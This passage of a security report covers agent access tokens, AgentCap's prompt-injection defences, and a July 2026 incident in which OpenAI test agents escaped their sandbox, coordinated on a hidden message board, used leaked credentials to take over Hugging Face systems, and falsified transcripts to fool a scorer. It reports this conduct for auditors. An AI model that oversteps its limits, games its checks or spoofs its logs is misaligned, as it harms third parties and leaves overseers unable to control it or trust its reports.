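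Miller and colleagues concede that the argument fails if programs can copy tokens like text, as in an attack that Boebert published in 1984. Alice has low security clearance and a token for writing to a low-security area of memory. She writes the token into that area. Bob, who has access to secrets, is allowed to read the area, so he picks up the token and can now write secrets where Alice will see them. The attack works only if Alice can store a token wherever she can store data. Most of the systems that Miller and colleagues discuss keep tokens and data apart, and they cite a formal proof that this separation is enough to confine access.

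Macaroons, Biscuit tokens and UCANs are all data in this sense. An agent that can see its token can copy it into a shared note, as Alice does, and any agent that reads the note can try to use it. The company could prevent this by having the launcher keep the tokens, attach them to requests, and show each agent only a label such as "token 1".

The system can also keep track of copies. Gligor, in *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*, proposed that the operating system keep a graph of who had copied each token to whom, stored where the programs concerned can't reach it. Lopriore, in *Access control lists in password capability environments*, combines tokens with an access control list for each object, partly so that owners can review access. Both approaches give the auditor a list of who can access an object, but they need central records, which simple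 tokens don't.

*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, a 2007 paper by Miller, Donnelley and Karp, introduces the Horton protocol, which adds a record of responsibility. When the ticket agent shares its access with a helper, the ticket service makes a new token for the helper instead of having the agent copy its own. The service seals the new token so that only the helper can open it. According to Terse Systems' *Responsibility Tracking (Horton)*, this sealing lets the software establish which principal a request came from. The service can then attribute the helper's requests to the helper and cut it off without stopping the ticket agent.

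The ticket agent could still use its own token to make requests on behalf of someone else. Horton would then assign responsibility to the ticket agent, which seems fair, but the auditor wouldn't learn who had asked the agent to make the request. Horton was designed for systems whose tokens are references between objects. Karp wrote in *A thought on principals* (2025), an online discussion, that assigning responsibility is more direct when the tokens are certificates.

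Miller, Donnelley and Karp argue that responsibility isn't enough by itself, because acting after the event works well only if somebody has already limited attackers to damage that others can repair. Their example is a wiki that lets strangers edit pages because strangers can read the page history but not change it. PocketOS's token, by contrast, let its holder delete the backups along with the database.

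### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies many of these ideas to an agent's tool calls. The agent proposes each call with a stated purpose, and a policy engine outside the model runs seven checks. If all of them pass, the engine signs a short-lived token, which a gateway verifies before passing the call to the tool. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must appear in a trusted source such as the user's instructions, so AgentCap refuses a recipient that appears only in a document the agent retrieved.

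An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session. With action $a$, resource $r$, call budget $b$, expiry $e$ and remaining delegation depth $d$, the new token must satisfy

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d.$$

The resource stays the same, so the ticket agent couldn't narrow "tickets" to "ticket 5531" as it could with a macaroon. The rule also compares each new token only with its parent, so by itself it would let an agent with a budget of 5 calls create two tokens with 5 calls each. Schrock's shared store addresses this problem.

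AgentCap makes each decision and creates its audit record in the same step, and puts the record's identifier into the token before signing the token. It also records refusals. But because agents receive tokens one call at a time, these records show only what an agent asked for. To find out what it could have done, the auditor has to determine which tokens the engine would have issued on request.

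Whether the engine approves a request depends partly on the agent's past behaviour. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default. An anomaly, such as a refused request, multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One anomaly lowers the starting score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal results before it can send money again. An auditor who has the policy but not the agent's score at 02:30 can't tell whether the engine would have approved a payment then.

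A second tool checks the policy before any agent runs. It lists which permissions an agent could hold at the same time and looks for combinations that would let sensitive data leave. For the banking policy, it examined all 55 pairs among 11 permissions and found nine that the policy prohibits, but no route for data to leave. This comes close to the list an auditor wants, although the check assumes that the policy describes each of the agent's tools correctly.

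Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap by running two older OpenAI models with and without it on two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Both benchmarks test whether hidden text can make an agent do something harmful.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
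| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

These are large reductions, and with GPT-5.4 no attack succeeded in 949 attempts on AgentDojo or 1,054 on InjecAgent. But the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run. Both benchmarks date from 2024, so their attacks weren't designed to get round AgentCap.

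Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies themselves, using the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks, though they fixed the policies before testing. A real company has to write its policy without knowing every task in advance. Having people write the policy may account for part of AgentCap's advantage over Progent, an earlier system in which the model writes its own policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents completed 74.88% of tasks under attack with AgentCap and 59.64% with Progent, which also let more attacks succeed.

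The bound didn't stop every attack with GPT-4o. Some of the successful attacks targeted only the text of the agent's answer, and no check on tool calls can stop those. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a source that nobody had marked as untrusted.

Suresh and Gao designed five further scenarios. In one, AgentCap issued only the four permissions that the task required, whereas ambient authority would have given the agent all eight. In another, it blocked three malicious calls that ambient authority allowed. It also rejected nine attempts to extend or reuse delegated access, and two forbidden combinations of permissions. These results confirm that the mechanism does what its designers intended, but they are weak evidence about attacks the designers didn't think of. Suresh and Gao also assume throughout that an attacker can't bypass the gateway, so they don't test whether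 enforcement is complete.

### Which proposals are in use

Several of the current proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. An individual draft represents its author's view, and no IETF working group has endorsed it.

| Proposal | Status in November 2026 |
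|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Published standard, in wide use |
| RFC 9396 | Published standard |
| OAuth 2.1 | Working-group draft, in its seventh year |
| AAuth, a protocol for agents' access to services | Individual draft, version 10 |
| Schrock's bounded receipts | Individual draft, version 06, from the company EMILIA Protocol |
| Macaroons | Published design with no formal standard |
| AgentCap | Research system |

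Even the comparison by Zagidulin and Caballero is a release candidate that still needs approval from the Decentralized Identity Foundation's steering committee. In slides on macaroons, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them, but he also shows how they can work with ordinary OAuth fields. If someone adds an earlier expiry time to a macaroon, for example, the OAuth server reports the earlier time.

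Most OAuth services still issue tokens that work for anyone who has them. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, OAuth 2.1 would recommend tying tokens to a key but wouldn't require it. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tool servers, specifies OAuth-based access to them. Suresh and Gao note that the protocol has no standard way to state the purpose of a single call or the source of its arguments.

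When one service calls another to complete a task, AAuth deliberately doesn't require attenuation, in which the second service's permissions must be a subset of the first's, because a server acting for the user judges each step against the overall task. AAuth describes this as more flexible than a strict rule. An auditor therefore can't use the first grant in an AAuth chain as an upper bound on the later ones, and needs the server's record of every step.

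## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal security test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The incident is an unusually good test of the ideas in the earlier sections. Both companies published detailed accounts, and researchers from two outside organisations read the agents' transcripts. The agents could do far more than OpenAI had intended, and no single list of permissions would have shown this.

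### What OpenAI intended and what the agents did

The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block such work in its public products, to measure the models' full skill. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal tests.

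Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July they reached the public internet and began exchanging messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of Hugging Face users online. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production machines, and by early 12 July they had broad access to its internal systems. Many of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 that morning, for reasons the outside researchers couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

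| What OpenAI intended | What the agents brought about |
|---|---|
| Each agent works alone | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| No direct internet access, with packages supplied by an internal service | Access to the public internet from 8 July |
| Each agent attacks only its assigned target | Commands run on 41 Hugging Face production workers, full control of at least one machine, administrator-equivalent access to at least one cluster, and copies of four private code repositories |

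A worker here is a program that processes users' datasets, and a cluster is a group of machines managed together. "At least one" is the safest wording because OpenAI mentions one cluster in its summary but later describes "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters". These statements could both be true if the agents had administrator rights over one cluster and control of machines in another.

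The left-hand column describes OpenAI's general design, but the settings varied from job to job, and some jobs allowed limited web browsing. An auditor would need the settings for a particular agent's run to establish what it was permitted to do, and OpenAI hasn't published those settings.

### Where the authority came from

The agents' authority came from at least five sources, and an auditor would have had to look for each in a different place.

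OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same credential for the package service so agents could install software. In May, agents discovered they could also use the credential to leave notes for one another. According to OpenAI, they did this "without exploiting a vulnerability". Each agent had permission to write to the service, and therefore authority to influence any agent that read what it wrote. Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the notes by late June, but the company says their significance wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

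Agents could still communicate through the package service after OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service and then overloaded it, so OpenAI rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July and made the credential change. Two days later, agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that posting there required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. An auditor who tracked only the shared credential would have wrongly concluded that the agents could no longer communicate this way.

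Software flaws gave the agents a second kind of access. The agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet, and other flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands there. An auditor reading OpenAI's written rules would have concluded that the agents had no internet access. Taking account of the flaw discovered in June wouldn't have changed that conclusion once OpenAI had blocked it. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, soon after the rebuild, but about 35 hours later agents got through by another route. At most, OpenAI could have claimed that the agents had no internet access unless the package service had another flaw that they could find.

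The agents also used credentials that people had accidentally published. OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials, all with write access, in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues describe the same discovery but mention only two working credentials, and neither account explains the difference. Anyone deciding which credentials to replace should use the larger number.

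OpenAI's configuration could not have listed these credentials, since they belonged to other people's accounts on another company's service. They were also useless to the agents until they had internet access. In the notation of the section on permission and authority, the link is

$$\{\text{reach the internet},\ \text{obtain a published credential}\} \Rightarrow \text{act as that Hugging Face user}.$$

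The agents also used published credentials to reach other services. The Hacker News reports that they used one of the four outside accounts mentioned in the first section to relay traffic and another to store data.

At Hugging Face, an over-privileged credential extended the agents' access much further. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent that controlled one worker read a secret belonging to a connector for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The secret let the agent list about 54 destinations and gain administrator-equivalent access to a cluster. A blog post by the security vendor Akamai, *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, describes this step as finding "the one credential scoped to everything instead of to one thing".

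The connector may have needed broad access for its own work, but a worker that processes strangers' datasets presumably had no need to read the connector's secret. Hugging Face could in principle have found this route before the intrusion by using its own records to list which secrets each worker could read and what each secret gave access to. An ordinary permissions review was probably more likely to catch this route than any other the agents took.

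Finally, agents inherited access from earlier agents. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test recovered material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage. It included a key for signing credentials, which the new agents used to make themselves administrators of the service. OpenAI points out that they didn't need to keep a hidden program running, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. Deleting the administrator accounts would therefore not have ended their access unless the signing key was also replaced.

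OpenAI counts the events of 19 July separately from the attack on Hugging Face, but agents could inherit credentials in those events too. One agent posted Hugging Face credentials on the message board, where agents that started later could pick them up. A list of what an agent had when its run began would have missed these credentials unless someone had also read the board.

### The authority of a group

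The agents shared a message board, which makes it hard to say what any single agent could have done. One agent found the user credentials and worked out how to read files from Hugging Face's machines. Another was the first to run commands there. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack.

An agent that had just joined the board could have had much of the authority of the most successful agent there, because it could use the credentials and programs that others had posted, or ask another agent to act for it. An auditor who read only the new agent's transcript would see a few questions on a message board and could easily conclude that the agent had little access.

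Cooperation also produced results that agents probably couldn't have achieved alone. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. In one case, agents urged another to go ahead with an experiment that would end its run, although it still had a very large budget left. Wijk and colleagues caution that, without further tests, it is hard to know how difficult these results were to achieve, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

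Even so, testing one agent in an empty copy of the sandbox would not have reliably shown what the group could do. A faithful replay would need the other agents, the contents of the board and several days of running time.

### What 17,600 actions represent

The most often quoted figure about the attack is Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions. The interactive replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives the count as 17,613, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes these as the actions "that we were able to recover", so the count is a lower bound.

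The replay also covers systems outside Hugging Face. It begins at 02:28 on 9 July, in a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The agents took over the sandbox and used it as a base. They first got data out of a Hugging Face production machine more than two days later, at 04:38 on 11 July. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, Hugging Face combined its own logs with agent logs recovered from the sandbox.

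Hugging Face used language models to analyse the records. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that using this model kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. An auditor who expects to depend on a commercial model should probably test it on such material before an incident.

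The article in SC Media adds evidence that didn't come from either company's logs. The agents had stored some of their working material in two public Hugging Face repositories, where a monitoring service had catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. The objects include tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes, or 8% of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. This material is enough to check individual commands from the period when the agents were gaining access fastest, but not the whole attack.

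### How the companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems. This was the separate activity by agents that had inherited the signing key, so at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. Investigators traced the agents' files to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

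Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion into its own systems. It also told OpenAI that it had found the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls the discovery about the credentials his favourite detail of the story.

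The credentials alone would have suggested a link but not proved it. Two unrelated attackers can find the same published credential, and OpenAI doesn't say whether these two credentials had been published or were stolen from Hugging Face's systems. The hostname and the storage account make a coincidence very unlikely, because there is no obvious reason an unrelated attack would have involved either. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

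Neither company could have connected the attack to OpenAI's transcripts using only its own logs. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but didn't know who was running the agents, and OpenAI had the transcripts but hadn't recognised them as evidence of an attack on Hugging Face. They made the connection seven days after the agents lost access, and only because OpenAI reported credentials it had found while investigating something else.

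### Which model did what

Two OpenAI models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose usual safeguards OpenAI had switched off or reduced for this test. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though they can't rule out a small contribution from other models.

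OpenAI's records show which model each run used, so the investigators could assign actions to models. To identify the model that wrote a message, they looked for the run whose transcript contained the action that posted it. They tested this on 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the runs in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the message board, although the transcripts were missing some of what those runs did.

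The agents also had trouble attributing messages to one another, because they used nicknames on the board and anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted public keys. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but at least one agent appears to have trusted a signed message without checking it.

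OpenAI attributes the main chain of events at Hugging Face to an agent running on the internal model. The agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did less. One created a repository using exposed credentials, another ran commands on a single worker, and two others read small amounts of private or protected data. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents could have done at least this much, and possibly more.

The agent that ran commands on a worker obtained temporary credentials for the machine hosting that worker. The credentials let it read information about the machine and the programs on it. When the agent tried to list resources more widely and to read stored secrets, Hugging Face's systems denied those requests.

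These refusals are good evidence of what the credentials the agent was using allowed, but much weaker evidence of what the agent could do. Agents on the internal model had found a way to get far wider access, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents could read the same message board. One of them took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The agent that was refused might also have got further if it had looked there for another credential.

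Transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. From its logs, Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in how the test's scoring software worked and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified learning about the scorer as the main motive for roughly 60%. The investigators didn't check these classifications carefully, and the motives often overlapped.

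### The outside investigation

Two of the three investigators, Wijk and Cotra, work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The third, Greenblatt, was under contract to METR and works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

The investigators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised other systems, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

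The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them.

The model used in the analysis was one of the two under investigation. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they say they can't rule out that it misled them. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. In another, the model missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Findings that depend on counting or classifying hundreds of transcripts should therefore be treated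 with more caution than the quotations.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

Some of the transcripts contained false records. Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears in the transcript with the result "SPOOFTEST".

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests. Their search missed at least one transcript that they knew an agent had falsified, so the true share among these transcripts is probably somewhat higher. But OpenAI gave them only transcripts from agents that had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the attack. The share among all the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched could be much lower.

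The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents never mentioned deceiving people in their reasoning, but the false records could still have misled a human auditor.

OpenAI's account appears to conflict with this finding. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", yet the outside investigators found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The statements may be compatible if OpenAI means that nobody altered the logs after the software wrote them, since the software could have accurately recorded false output from a tool. OpenAI's monitors may also use a different record. Neither report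 establishes whether either explanation is correct.

The falsification left one useful trace in the agents' transcripts, which show the steps they first had to take. An auditor who finds those steps can treat later tool results as unconfirmed unless an independent record, such as the log of the service that received the request, confirms them.

Gaps were more common than falsehoods. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its environment had reset and erased the most recent entries. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

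### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and supplied all the data. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it gave feedback on emphasis and tone. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100. The investigators also accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. These terms make it reasonable to question the report's independence.

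Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. But they write that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims.

How the investigators got the transcripts is also partly reassuring. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. They could then check the transcripts against the board, although OpenAI had supplied both.

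The investigation's terms matter more for the extent of the agents' access than for the findings about their behaviour, some of which are unflattering to OpenAI. The extent of access was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and relied on the two companies' timelines for technical details of the attack. The claim that agents gained administrator-equivalent access to a Hugging Face cluster therefore depends on the companies' own evidence. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it doesn't say which ones.

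### "No evidence of" and "did not happen"

The accounts contain several reassuring statements, some of which are easy to read as stronger than they are.

| Statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| On 16 July, Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host there) | Whether tampering had occurred that its review hadn't found |
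| Hugging Face verified that its published packages were clean | Whether the agents could have altered them |
| OpenAI found no evidence that any job had run an altered program that agents had placed in its package service | Whether a job ran it without leaving a record |
| Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board, but couldn't rule it out | Whether agents deleted any on 19 July, when they had the rights to do so and OpenAI hadn't yet copied the board |

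Hugging Face checked the packages themselves, so the claim about packages is stronger than the other three, which depend on how complete the records were. If the check was sound, nobody had altered the packages it covered. In a personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds that even a firm finding that no unauthorised package went out doesn't mean that the agents lacked write access.

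On 13 July, agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to the program. OpenAI reports that the proposal was closed without reaching a release, so it did not harm Hugging Face's products. However, the agents had been able to write to the repository, and an auditor would still have to establish whether they could also have approved the change.

Statements about which customer data the agents accessed also need dates. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that Hugging Face said in July that the only customer content the agents had accessed was solutions to ExploitGym tasks, stored in five datasets. A month later, OpenAI listed a private 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, another benchmark, and protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models. The two benchmarks share many tasks, so Hugging Face may have been describing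 some of the same material; otherwise, its July statement was incomplete.

Even proof that the agents didn't do something wouldn't show that they were unable to do it. One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. In its reasoning, it called this a huge ethical risk, and as far as Wijk and colleagues know, it left the machines alone. A perfect log of Hugging Face's systems would show that this agent deleted nothing. The investigators know only from its transcript that it could have deleted the machines.
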